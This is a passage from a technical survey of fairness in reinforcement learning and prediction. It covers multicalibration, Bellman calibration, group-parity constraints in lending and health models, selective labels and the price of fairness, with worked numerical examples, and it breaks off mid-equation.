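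Which property matters more depends partly on what the decision-maker could have known. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defends calibration with the example of a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the second city's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The defence is weaker for a bank, which can often tell good borrowers from bad ones by collecting better information.

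### Calibration for overlapping groups

A bank can also satisfy calibration without trying to tell applicants apart. If it gives everyone in group A a score of 0.32, the group's average repayment rate, the score is perfectly calibrated, but the bank refuses the 20 applicants it could have identified as good risks.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore proposed *multicalibration*, which requires approximate calibration in every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and needn't correspond to categories such as race or sex. A collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes. If one of these groups consists of the 20 good risks, a blanket score of 0.32 does not meet this requirement.

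Their algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a group and a score at which predictions and outcomes differ by too much on average. It shifts those predictions to close the gap, then looks again. Correcting a gap of Δ for a share s of the population lowers the mean squared error by sΔ², so the process has to stop, and multicalibration, unlike equal error rates, doesn't reduce the original predictor's accuracy. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the computing time grows in proportion to that number unless the collection of groups has a structure that makes it easy to search.

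Multicalibration protects people against careless learning but does not correct biased records. It has also had little use in industry. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) attribute this to earlier methods that required engineers to list the groups by hand, did not scale, or worsened other performance measures. They propose a method for very large systems at Meta.

Some versions of multicalibration also apply to predictions made one after another and do not assume that the population stays the same. Outcomes can depend on past events, including the effects of earlier decisions. Suppose a forecaster makes T predictions, knowing the true probability each time, and rounds each one to one of m levels. Rounding adds at most about T/m to the total calibration error, and chance variation adds about √(mT). These are equal when m = T^(1/3), which gives a total error of about T^(2/3).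 For a million predictions, that means 100 levels and an average error of about 0.01 per prediction.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can achieve error substantially below T^(2/3) if the groups may depend on the predictions themselves, even with only three groups. Ordinary calibration, without groups, is slightly easier. For a fixed number of groups defined only by people's characteristics, the error grows no faster than for ordinary calibration. These guarantees still hold when the agent is changing the population. However, they cover only one-step outcomes and assume that the forecaster sees every outcome, which a lender does not.

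### When the prediction is a long-term value

An agent in an MDP often needs to predict a return instead of a single outcome. The full return may take years to observe, and it depends on the policy the agent follows in the meantime. For example, a prediction of a patient's health over ten years is conditional on a particular plan of care.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get around the wait by checking predictions one step at a time. Let v(s) be the predicted return from state s under a fixed policy π. The predictor is Bellman calibrated if

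v(s) = E[r + γv(s′) | v(s)], with actions chosen by π

Across all states with the same predicted value, the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state must average to that value. Suppose a hospital predicts a value of 10 for a set of patients, with γ = 0.9. If their next rewards average 2 and their next predictions average 8, the sum is 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, so the prediction of 10 is too high.

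The true values always pass this test, but badly wrong predictions can pass it too. Suppose patients in group A gain 0.6 units of health at every step and patients in group B gain 1.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, their true values are 6 and 14. If a predictor gives everyone 10, the reward plus the discounted next prediction is 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 for group A and 1.4 + 9 = 10.4 for group B. If the groups are the same size, these average 10, so the predictor is perfectly Bellman calibrated. Yet it overstates group A's value by 4 and understates group B's by 4, although the one-step gaps are only 0.4. This difference grows as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

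Van der Laan and Kallus correct an existing predictor by sorting states into bins by predicted value. They replace the predictions in each bin with the bin's average of r + γv(s′), then repeat the calculation with the new predictions until the predictions stop changing. If the data come from a different policy, they reweight the data. For example, an action that π takes 60% of the time and the old policy took 20% gets a weight of 3. With B bins and n recorded steps, the remaining calibration error is about √(B/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and errors in the weights.

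In simulations where the original predictor was trained on outdated rewards, recalibration reduced the mean squared error by 37%. When training had stopped too early, it reduced the error by about 22%. For a well-trained predictor of a simulated hopping robot's returns, the paper's preferred method cut the calibration error by more than a fifth but left the squared one-step error almost unchanged. Recalibration can correct the scale of a predictor, but it can't recover differences that the predictor doesn't capture, such as the one between groups A and B.

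The bins in this work are levels of predicted value, and no published study appears to have applied Bellman calibration separately to demographic groups. Where each state describes one person, the extension looks straightforward. The condition would become

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′) | v(s), group]

and the predictor that gives everyone 10 would fail it for both groups. The main obstacle would be data. With 20 bins, √(B/n) is about 0.04 for a group with 10,000 recorded steps and 0.2 for a group with 500. If the state describes a whole population, as in the earlier lending models, a state doesn't belong to any group, and the designer would first need a separate prediction of each group's return.

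Another approach is to calibrate the agent's model of the environment. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that a model with calibrated transition probabilities gives the correct overall value for a policy. That value is an average over all the states the policy visits, so it too can be correct when the model overestimates the value for one group and underestimates it for another.

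Any such guarantee also holds only while the policy stays the same. If a hospital uses calibrated values to change whom it treats, those values still describe its old policy, so it has to calibrate again.

### A separate safety threshold for each group

In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) calibrate thresholds separately for each group in offline learning, where the agent learns from past records without experimenting. The records come from a programme for people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. At each step, care workers had chosen one of nine actions, such as a phone call, a home visit or no contact. The reward was negative after an adverse event, such as an acute medical episode, and zero otherwise.

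The method first predicts the risk of an adverse event in each state. It then sets a threshold for each group, below which a state counts as safe, in one of two ways:

- *Equal coverage* sets each group's threshold so that about 90% of its states count as safe.
- *Capped harm* sets the highest threshold at which the rate of adverse events among the group's safe states stays within 2 percentage points of a common target.

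Groups with fewer than 200 records are assigned the threshold for the whole population. Finally, a simple model learns to imitate what care workers did in the safe states.

With equal coverage by race, between 87.5% and 88.1% of each group's states counted as safe, and 1.1% to 1.2% of these safe states involved an adverse event. With capped harm, 99.6% to 99.7% of each group's states counted as safe, and 1.6% to 1.8% of these involved an adverse event. The policy's estimated value was about −0.1659 in both cases. Plain imitation of the care workers and a version with one threshold for everyone had the same value to four decimal places.

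These results provide little evidence on whether separate thresholds help. The study's tables don't give coverage by group under the single threshold, so the improvement in fairness has no baseline. The harm cap also had almost no effect. The common target can't be below zero, so the cap was at least 2%, which is higher than the adverse-event rate in the states the method accepted. This would explain why the method accepted nearly all states, and why changing the setting that determines the common target made no difference.

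Basu and colleagues attribute the near-identical values to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple estimation method. A more flexible neural-network method gave values from −4.3 to 4.2, although the rewards were never positive. The paper states that the value estimates for racial groups overlap, but the 95% interval for white patients (−0.151 to −0.107) is entirely above that for patients classed as "other" (−0.235 to −0.180).

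The guarantee for small groups is weak. If the target is 90%, a group with 200 calibration records is guaranteed only about 80% coverage at 95% confidence. With 10,000 records, the guaranteed coverage is almost 89%.

The thresholds classify states, not actions, so they can't show that a home visit is safer than a phone call for a particular patient. Equal coverage removes the riskiest tenth or so of each group's states from training, and the patients in those states probably most need good decisions. If one group has higher risks, its threshold is higher too, so a patient with a 5% risk may count as safe in that group and unsafe in another. This loses the main advantage of calibrated scores, which is that the same score justifies the same treatment. Capped harm is closer to calibration because it depends on each group's actual outcomes.

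### Calibrated predictions and harmful decisions

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that a decision-maker who has only a calibrated prediction to go on does best by acting as if it were correct. This holds for any payoffs, so a bank and a regulator with different goals can both rely on the same prediction.

The guarantee covers average results, and a calibrated score may omit useful information. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), calibration is strictly weaker than predicting as well as the data allow. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows that acting on a calibrated clinical model does no worse in expectation than treating everyone or nobody, but can harm subgroups. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose risk score is above 50%. If half the patients with a score of 0.6 have a true risk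 of 0.9 and half have 0.3, the score is calibrated, but the lower-risk half get a treatment they would be better off without. Multicalibration helps if one of the groups it covers separates these patients.

A more serious problem arises when the decision changes the outcome, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. The theorem about trusting predictions assumes that the decision can't affect the outcome, just as it can't affect tomorrow's rain. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital predicts each patient's chance of surviving six months and treats those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though they respond to it better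 than patients with slow-growing tumours.

The table adds invented survival rates to this example.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with radiotherapy | 80% | 50% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 80% | 30% |
| Prediction from records in which everyone was treated | 80% | 50% |
| Survival after the hospital treats only those above 60% | 80% | 30% |

The model was perfectly calibrated when the hospital adopted it, but its use lowered survival for patients with fast-growing tumours by 20 points. Its predictions also separated survivors from non-survivors more accurately, because the survival gap between the two kinds of patient widened. A hospital that monitored only this accuracy would conclude that the model was working well. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found such cases without assuming extreme treatment effects.

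A calibration check would detect a change, since the model still predicts 50% survival for patients who now survive 30% of the time. But the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records. The retrained model would predict 30%, be perfectly calibrated again, and support the decision to withhold treatment. Calibrating it separately for each kind of tumour would not help, because its predictions would already be correct for both.

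A beneficial model can fail the same checks. If doctors give effective drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the predictions look too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has not changed the outcomes, and so was useless for the decision.

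Bellman calibration has the same weakness when it is applied to the value of the current policy. If a health service neglects a group, a low predicted value for that group is correct, but it is not an estimate of what better care would achieve. To compare treatments, the hospital needs a prediction for each action, as in Q(s,a), that is accurate for each group. Van der Laan and Kallus show that their method also works for Q-values, but only where the records contain enough examples of that action. Once the hospital has stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, its new records contain no examples of how such patients respond to it.

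## Requiring equal long-term outcomes across groups

Predictions can be correct for every group while one group fares far worse than another, as in the example of patients with fast-growing tumours. Group parity compares what happens to the groups. In reinforcement learning, the usual version requires similar returns. The agent maximises the decision-maker's return J(π), but only among policies that satisfy

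|J_i(π) − J_j(π)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j

Here J_i(π) is the expected return of a member of group i, and ε is the largest gap the designer will accept. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) treat this limit on the gap as demographic parity applied to returns. They let the decision-maker and the groups have different rewards. In their lending example, the bank's reward is its profit, while an applicant's reward is 1 for each loan and 0 for each refusal.

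### Turning the limit into a penalty

The problem resembles a *constrained MDP*, in which the agent maximises one return while keeping others within fixed limits. A delivery robot might maximise deliveries subject to a limit on battery use. In a standard constrained MDP, each limit applies to a single return, and all the returns come from the same environment. Here, the limit applies to the difference between two groups' returns, and the groups may respond differently to the same action. In Satija and colleagues' lending example, a refusal can lower the credit scores of one group but never those of the other.

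A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve for the visit frequencies, as in the method of Cousins and colleagues. Limiting the gap in long-term outcomes adds two linear inequalities for each pair of groups, and a linear programme finds the best policy.

An agent that has to learn often uses a penalty instead. If group A is ahead of group B, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_A(π) − J_B(π) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

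The multiplier λ is a price for each unit of the gap, and the method searches for the right price:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Find the policy that maximises L. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do this, because the penalty only lowers the reward for benefiting A and raises the reward for benefiting B.
3. Measure the gap under that policy.
4. Add η × (gap − ε) to λ, where η is a step size, but never let λ fall below 0.
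5. Return to step 2. At the end, use a random mixture of the policies found along the way.

Suppose a bank sees one applicant from each group in every round. It earns 0.5 on average from a loan to A and loses 0.2 on a loan to B. The gap may be at most 0.4 loans per round. Without this limit, the bank always lends to A and never to B, so the gap is 1. In the penalised problem, a loan to B is worth λ − 0.2, so the bank lends to B when λ is above 0.2. With η = 0.3, λ rises from 0 to 0.18 and then to 0.36, then cycles through 0.36, 0.24, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.18. The bank lends to B at three of these five values, or in 60% of rounds over the cycle. The average gap is therefore 0.4, and the bank earns 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.38 per round.

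No policy in the cycle has a gap of 0.4, though. Three have a gap of 0 and two have a gap of 1, so a designer who deploys the latest policy may get one that breaks the limit.

A simpler alternative fixes the weight on the penalty in advance. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, call their version Fair-PPO. Its penalty is

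α × (gap in rewards over the last episode) + β × (gap in predicted future returns)

The designer chooses α and β but can't know in advance how large the gap will be. La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day, some with impaired mobility. Plain PPO treated 106 patients a day, with a gap of 6.83 between the average rewards of patients with and without impairments. One Fair-PPO setting treated the same number of patients and had a gap of 6.62, while another had a slightly larger gap than plain PPO, at 6.98. A third had the smallest gap of all these methods, 5.31, but treated the fewest patients, 69 a day. SOTO, an earlier method that maximises a welfare function, treated 240 patients a day but had a gap of 9.10.

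### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that searches for the right penalty may exceed the limit many times before finding it. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021) was an early attempt to put group fairness into a constrained MDP. According to Satija and colleagues, this method requires all groups to respond to decisions in the same way and updates the policy only once. It also assumes that choosing actions at random is fair, which can be false because random refusals do more damage to a group that recovers from them more slowly.

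Satija and colleagues designed an algorithm that, with high probability, stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. It needs a starting policy whose gap is known to be at most ε₀, which must be smaller than ε. In each episode it does the following:

1. For each pair of groups, it calculates the highest plausible return for one and the lowest plausible return for the other, given the data so far.
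2. It keeps only the policies for which this worst-case gap is at most ε, whichever group is ahead.
3. Among these, it runs the policy with the highest estimated return for the decision-maker, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.
4. If the data are still so poor that even the starting policy has a worst-case gap above (ε + ε₀)/2, it runs the starting policy to collect more.

Suppose the two groups' returns may differ by at most 1, and a policy's estimated returns are 5.0 for one group and 4.5 for the other, each with a margin of error of 0.4. The worst-case gap is 5.4 − 4.1 = 1.3, so the algorithm rejects the policy, even though the estimated gap is 0.5. If more data reduce both margins to 0.2 and the estimates stay the same, the worst-case gap falls to 0.9 and the algorithm may use the policy.

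Regret over K episodes grows with √K. It is larger when ε₀ is close to ε, because the agent then has little room to experiment. In simulated lending with three different mixes of the two groups, the algorithm almost never broke the limit. A version that did not allow for estimation error had very low regret but broke the limit many times.

The starting policy in the lending example approves every applicant, so the gap between the groups is zero. But in Liu and colleagues' model, lending this widely lowers the scores of the least creditworthy borrowers. An algorithm can therefore satisfy its fairness constraint throughout training and still do harm that the chosen reward doesn't measure.

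*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several rewards at once and limits the gap between groups separately for each. A video service might want equal returns in both clicks and long-term engagement. The guarantees are similar: with high probability there are no violations in any task, and regret grows with √K. Song and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated river with seven positions, where two groups of swimmers face different currents. One task rewards reaching the far end and the other swimming past the third position. The algorithm of Satija and colleagues, trained on the first task, was fair on that task but had a large gap on the second. The new algorithm had no significant violations on either. The older algorithm had no information about the second task, so the test shows that fairness on one task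 may not carry over to a similar one, but not how often this happens.

### Equal over the whole episode or at every step

Parity in returns allows inequality at one time to offset inequality at another. Suppose a bank lends to 80% of group A and 20% of group B in the first year, then reverses the rates in the second. Over the two years, members of both groups can expect an average of one loan each, so their returns, measured in loans, are equal. But the groups' approval rates differ by 60 percentage points each year. If different people apply in the second year, those refused in the first do not benefit from the reversal.

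A bank can also approve both groups at the same rate at every step and leave them with unequal returns. Suppose it lends to half of each group in both years, and 90% of borrowers in A and 60% in B repay. If repaying adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, as Liu and colleagues assumed, A's average score rises by 52.5 points over the two years and B's falls by 15. The bank satisfies a limit on the difference in approval rates at each step, but the groups' average score changes differ by 67.5 points.

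If the per-step and long-term rules measure the same quantity, such as loans per person, exact parity at every step guarantees parity over the episode. But small permitted gaps can add up. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points a month, one group can receive 0.6 fewer loans per person than another over a year.

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require a lender to satisfy either demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step while maximising its return over the whole episode. The lender sees each applicant's features but not whether that applicant would repay. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities for each group from past episodes and adds a bonus for situations it has rarely seen. It then finds the best policy whose estimated gap between groups at each step is below a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate.

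Finding that policy is hard because the quantities being equalized depend on the policy itself. Under equal opportunity, for example, the number of good borrowers in year two depends on the lending policy in year one. The constraint compares two fractions whose numerators and denominators both depend on the policy, so it contains products of unknowns. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, and Deng and colleagues used commercial software to find approximate solutions.

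They proved that both the lender's shortfall and the unfairness shrink roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes. Cutting the unfairness to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times as many episodes. Unlike the guarantee of Satija and colleagues, theirs allows violations during learning.

Deng and colleagues tested their method on American credit scores, with eight steps per episode and a deliberately biased reward for the lender. For one group, a repaid loan added 0.1 times the borrower's score to the reward and a default subtracted 0.9 times the score. For the other group, the two figures were swapped. At a given level of reward, their method was less unfair than a lender with a squared penalty for the gap between groups. They acknowledge that stepwise constraints don't solve the problem that Liu and colleagues identified, because the lender's reward still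 differs from the borrowers' well-being.

### A regulator who looks for the worst-off group

Limiting the difference in returns between each pair of groups becomes impractical when there are many groups. Equal returns for men and women, and for richer and poorer people, don't guarantee equal returns for poor women. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, replace the limit on gaps with a minimum return for every group. Each state belongs to one or more groups, such as a neighbourhood with certain demographics, and any reward the agent collects there goes to all of them. If V^g is the total reward that group g receives in an episode and V is the total overall, the agent maximises V subject to

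V^g ≥ α for every group g

They treat this as a repeated game. A *learner* chooses a policy, and a *regulator* chooses a weight λ_g for each group, with the weights adding up to at most C. The learner wants a high value of

V + Σ λ_g(V^g − α), summed over all groups

and the regulator wants a low one. If every group has its minimum, the regulator's best response is to set all the weights to zero. Otherwise, it puts the full weight C on the group that is furthest below the minimum. The learner then solves an ordinary MDP in which rewards to that group count 1 + C times as much.

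For large collections of groups, the regulator needs a procedure that finds the worst-off group without checking every one. Given such a procedure, Eaton and colleagues proved three results:

- If the number of states is small enough to list, the game reaches an approximate solution in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of states and grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.
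- With very many states, a similar result holds for groups defined by combinations of attributes, provided that a standard algorithm can solve the learner's ordinary MDP.
- For arbitrary groups, a simpler algorithm called FairFictRL converges eventually, but possibly very slowly. In each round, both players respond to the average of the other's past choices.

A polynomial number of rounds can still be very large. With ten states, C = 25 and a permitted average regret of 0.1, the formula for the first result requires two trillion rounds.

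Only FairFictRL was tested, on a small network in which the agent moves from node to node. The nodes are grouped by their number of connections into three groups, and a visit gives a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the group. An agent without constraints goes to a node in the group with the highest reward and stays there, collecting up to 0.3 per step. With a minimum reward of 0.04 per step for each group, FairFictRL met all three minimums after a few rounds.

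Ignoring travel between nodes, the agent must spend 40% of its time in the lowest-paying group and 20% in the middle one, so it can earn at most 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.20 per step, a third less than before. The highest minimum that all three groups can meet is about 0.055, and requiring it lowers the total to 0.16. The test shows that the game works, but with only three groups that don't overlap, it is weak evidence of how the method would handle a million that do.

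A single minimum for all groups would also be unsuitable in that case, because V^g is a group's total rather than its average per member. A group found in only a few rarely visited states may be unable to reach the minimum under any policy. The framework allows a separate minimum for each group, but someone has to choose each one.

The solution is a random mixture of policies, like the one in the lending example, so a group may fall below its minimum under some of them. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only the shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy can't offset a shortfall under another.

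### Outcomes seen only for those selected

All these methods require measuring how each group is doing. A bank can easily count the loans it makes to each group, but measuring equal opportunity requires knowing who would have repaid, and the bank never learns this about the people it refuses. Statisticians call such outcomes *selective labels*.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that measuring fairness only among the people the bank accepts can give the wrong result. Take equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among applicants who would repay. Suppose each group has 100 such applicants, and the bank accepts 90 from A and 10 from B. The true gap is 80 percentage points. But if only accepted applicants are counted, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is zero whatever the bank does.

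A bank can instead train a model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose it wants to compare the share of each group that is able to repay. The measured gap is then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and e is how much the model overestimates repayment among those it refuses. Suppose 60% of group A and 51% of group B can repay. If the model is right about A on average but overestimates B's refused applicants by 15 percentage points, and the bank refuses 60% of B, the error adds 9 points to B's figure. The groups then look equal. An agent that trains to reduce the measured gap may therefore succeed by making the model's errors worse.

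The true gap is guaranteed to be at most ω if the measured gap and the contribution of the errors are both below ω/2. The bank can't observe those errors directly, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate them from applicants it accepted at some point during training, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. If a type of applicant makes up 10% of those refused but only 2% of those ever accepted, each accepted applicant of that type gets a weight of 5. This method works only if the bank has sometimes accepted every type of applicant it now refuses.

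Their algorithm, SELLF, adds a penalty for the measured gap and another for large weights. The weight penalty encourages the agent to accept some applicants despite uncertainty about them. The table shows results from simulated lending, where each lender started with 1,000 units and the target was an equal-opportunity gap of at most 0.05. POCAR is an earlier fairness algorithm.

| Lender | True gap | Final resources |
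|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, measuring accepted applicants only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR, told everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, always refusing the least promising applicants | 0.05 | 1,326 |

POCAR behaved almost exactly like the profit-only lender when it had data only on accepted applicants, as the theory predicts. SELLF met the target but earned 246 units instead of 625. It still earned more than POCAR with complete information, which suggests POCAR's result was not the best available. In a simulation of admissions to a preparatory course, which compared how many people in each group could pass an exam, no algorithm reached the target. SELLF reduced the gap only from 0.15 to 0.12, partly because the selection decisions had little influence on who could pass.

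Lee and colleagues warn against assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted, because this most harms groups that lenders have often refused. But the exploration that they and Valdrighi and colleagues recommend takes time to bring benefits. They cite an earlier study by Kilbertus and colleagues in which policies that explored at random overtook fixed rules only at the 50th time step. An institution that makes only a few rounds of decisions may never reach that point.

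### The price of fairness in one round and in many

A constraint can also cost much more in the short run than in the long run. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study this in a lending model based on that of Liu and colleagues. Their fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' average credit scores after the bank has acted to at most α. The *price of fairness* is the share of profit that the rule costs in the worst case:

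price = max over all problems of (1 − best profit with the rule / best profit without it)

Applicants fall into three categories by their chance of repaying. In the case Liu and colleagues tested where a default loses the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the boundaries are 80% and 67%. Loans to applicants above 80% make money and raise the applicants' expected scores, while loans to those below 67% lose money and lower expected scores. Applicants in between are "investment candidates", whose expected scores rise although the bank loses money on them.

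For a single round, Jabbari and Wang proved that the price is at least 1 − O(α), so a strict enough rule can cost almost all the profit. Suppose two groups have nearly the same average score, but everyone in A would repay a loan and only half of B would. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1 point, while a default costs the bank 1.1 and lowers the score by 1 point. Loans to B leave B's average unchanged, but lending to everyone in A would raise A's average by 1 point. If the permitted gap is 0.05 points, the bank can therefore lend to only about 5% of A. It loses about 95% of its profit without making anyone in B better off.

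This is a worst case, since repayment rarely changes so sharply with a tiny difference in score. According to a further theorem, the loss can be just as large when the groups' score distributions are almost identical. The proof uses groups that differ only in a small share of their members, who are also the only people the bank lends to. If that share is 1%, lending to all of them moves a group's average by at most 0.01 points, so a permitted gap of 0.05 causes no loss. The theorem therefore applies only when α is much smaller than the share of people who differ.

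Over many rounds, the bank can lend to everyone in the top two categories of both groups and stop lending to anyone who defaults. Borrowers who keep repaying eventually reach the maximum score, at which they always repay. Jabbari and Wang proved that under this policy, with at least 99% probability, the gap between the groups shrinks and the price of fairness falls to roughly the highest default rate among eligible applicants. If the bank instead observes several loans to each person before changing their score, the price falls to zero.

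The price falls because the early losses are temporary. If all eligible borrowers reach the maximum score after T₀ of T rounds, and hardly anyone defaults, the proof implies a price of at most about

(T₀/T) × (1 + (gain from a repaid loan + loss from a default) / gain from a repaid loan)

With T₀ = 20 and a gain and loss of 2 each, the limit is 60% over 100 rounds and 6% over 1,000. This calculation weights every round equally. For a bank with a discount factor of 0.9, the first 20 rounds make up 88% of the total weight, so the price need not become small however long the process lasts.

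The main theorem also requires borrowers to be very reliable. Every eligible applicant's chance of default must be at most β/(N × the maximum score), where β is less than A's lead among eligible applicants and N is a large constant. With β = 10, a maximum score of 100 and N = 10, the limit is 1%. Lending to someone with a 1% chance of default is an unprofitable "investment" only if a default costs the bank at least 99 times what a repaid loan earns. In ordinary lending, the theorem would therefore cover few of the people the policy is meant to help. The permitted gap must also be wide enough to allow for people in the lowest category, who never get a loan.

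Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds, using default rates that don't satisfy all these assumptions. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a bank that maximised each round's profit or either of two banks that limited the gap in every round. The groups' average scores began at 90 and 70 out of 100, so both were already fairly creditworthy.

### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

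The agent can meet a limit on the gap by changing either group's return, so it changes whichever reduces its own reward less. In the earlier example, lending to B cost the bank 0.2 and refusing A cost it 0.5, so the bank lent to B more often. If a loan to B cost 0.7 instead, refusing A would be cheaper. The most profitable way to keep the gap at 0.4 would then be to lend to A in 40% of rounds and never to B, which would take away more than half of A's loans without giving B any.

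Satija and colleagues acknowledge this problem of levelling down. In one of their examples, two groups cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal, and one group moves unpredictably and takes longer. The fair policy sends the other group on a slightly longer route so that both take a similar time.

Setting a minimum avoids this. If the bank must lend to B in at least 60% of rounds, it has no reason to refuse A, so it lends to A every time and earns 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.08 per round. The gap is again 0.4, but both groups get more loans than under the limit on the gap, when the bank earned 0.2 per round.

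Eaton and colleagues point out that maximising the lowest group's return is better, or more exactly never worse, for every group than making returns equal. If some policy gives every group a return of x, the policy that maximises the lowest return gives the lowest group at least x, so every other group also gets at least x. As another safeguard, Blandin and Kash's no-harm condition compares each group's outcome with what it would get from a lender that maximises only profit.

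These remedies protect how much each group has, but someone may still object to the gap between groups. A minimum of 60% for B allows a gap of up to 40 percentage points to persist indefinitely. The gap matters most where people compete, because a loan that lets one business expand can hurt a rival that was refused one.

Safeguards against harm also work badly when there is a fixed amount to share. Suppose a college has 100 places, and its current policy gives 80 to group A and 20 to group B, which is equally large and equally qualified. The college can't give B more places without taking some from A, so a rule that no group may end up with less than it has now would keep the division at 80 to 20. A limit on the gap between the groups would require the college to change the division.

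## The approaches applied to one problem, and what each costs

Suppose an agency can help one of two groups in each round. Serving group 1 always gives that group a benefit of 1. Serving group 2 gives that group a benefit of 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The agency is invented for this comparison, but the payoffs are the same as those of the steady and risky options in the example by Liu and colleagues.

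The agency's reward is the total benefit, so it has no interest of its own. If it serves group 1 with probability p, the expected benefits are p for group 1 and 0.8(1 − p) for group 2.

### One round

Raising p always helps group 1 and hurts group 2, so every value of p is Pareto-optimal. A multi-objective method would return all of them and leave the choice to the agency. Most of the other rules pick a single value:

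| Rule | Chance of serving group 1 | Group 1's expected benefit | Group 2's expected benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Calibrated selection | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Nash welfare | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Maximin, or equal returns | 4/9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Here Nash welfare and maximin apply to expected returns. Their sum is 0.8 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Nash welfare depends on p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Maximin raises the lower return until the two are equal, so it gives the same policy as exact parity of returns.

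Action parity requires p to be at least 1/2, because the Q-values are 1 for serving group 1 and 0.8 for serving group 2. Every policy in the table except the last meets this requirement. Group 2 gains less per round of service, so the agency can equalise returns only by serving it more often than group 1, which action parity does not allow. The conflict disappears if the two groups' returns may differ by 0.1, because the agency can then choose p = 1/2.

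The two main families of welfare functions behave differently between the extremes. Maximising generalised Gini welfare gives p = 1 when the weight on the worst-off group is below 5/9 and p = 4/9 when it is above. At exactly 5/9, all values of p from 4/9 to 1 tie. Maximising α-fair welfare lowers p gradually as α rises, from 0.66 at α = 0.25 to 0.56 at α = 0.5, 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.47 at α = 2. The resulting policy satisfies action parity only if α is at most 1.

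The size of a benefit also affects the rules differently. Suppose a success for group 2 were worth 20 instead of 2. The sum rule would switch to always serving group 2, and action parity would require p to be at most 1/2. Maximin would serve group 1 with probability 8/9, because group 2 would need far less service to do as well as group 1. Calibrated selection would stay at 0.6, since it depends only on which group would benefit more, and Nash welfare would stay at 1/2, since it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each group's benefit.

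Expected Nash welfare and expected maximin are 0 for every p because one group always ends with nothing, so neither helps choose p, as in the earlier example of one kidney and two patients. Calibration within groups doesn't restrict p either, because a forecast that group 2 will benefit 40% of the time is correct however often the agency serves it.

The table assumes that the agency knows the payoffs. If it has to learn how much group 2 benefits, action parity requires it to choose between the groups by a fair coin toss until it can tell an average benefit of 0.8 from an average of 1. At 95% confidence, this takes roughly 92 observations of group 2, or 184 rounds, at an average loss of 0.1 per round. The agency can then serve group 1 every time and never group 2, so over 1,000 rounds it loses about 18 units of total benefit. The loss is 80 for calibrated selection, 100 for Nash welfare and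 111 for maximin, even if the agency knows the payoffs from the start.

### A second round

Now let each episode last two rounds, without discounting. Suppose that serving group 2 in the first round raises its chance of success in the second to 0.8, whether or not the first attempt succeeded. The first-round Q-values become

Q\*(serve group 1) = 1 + max(1, 0.8) = 2

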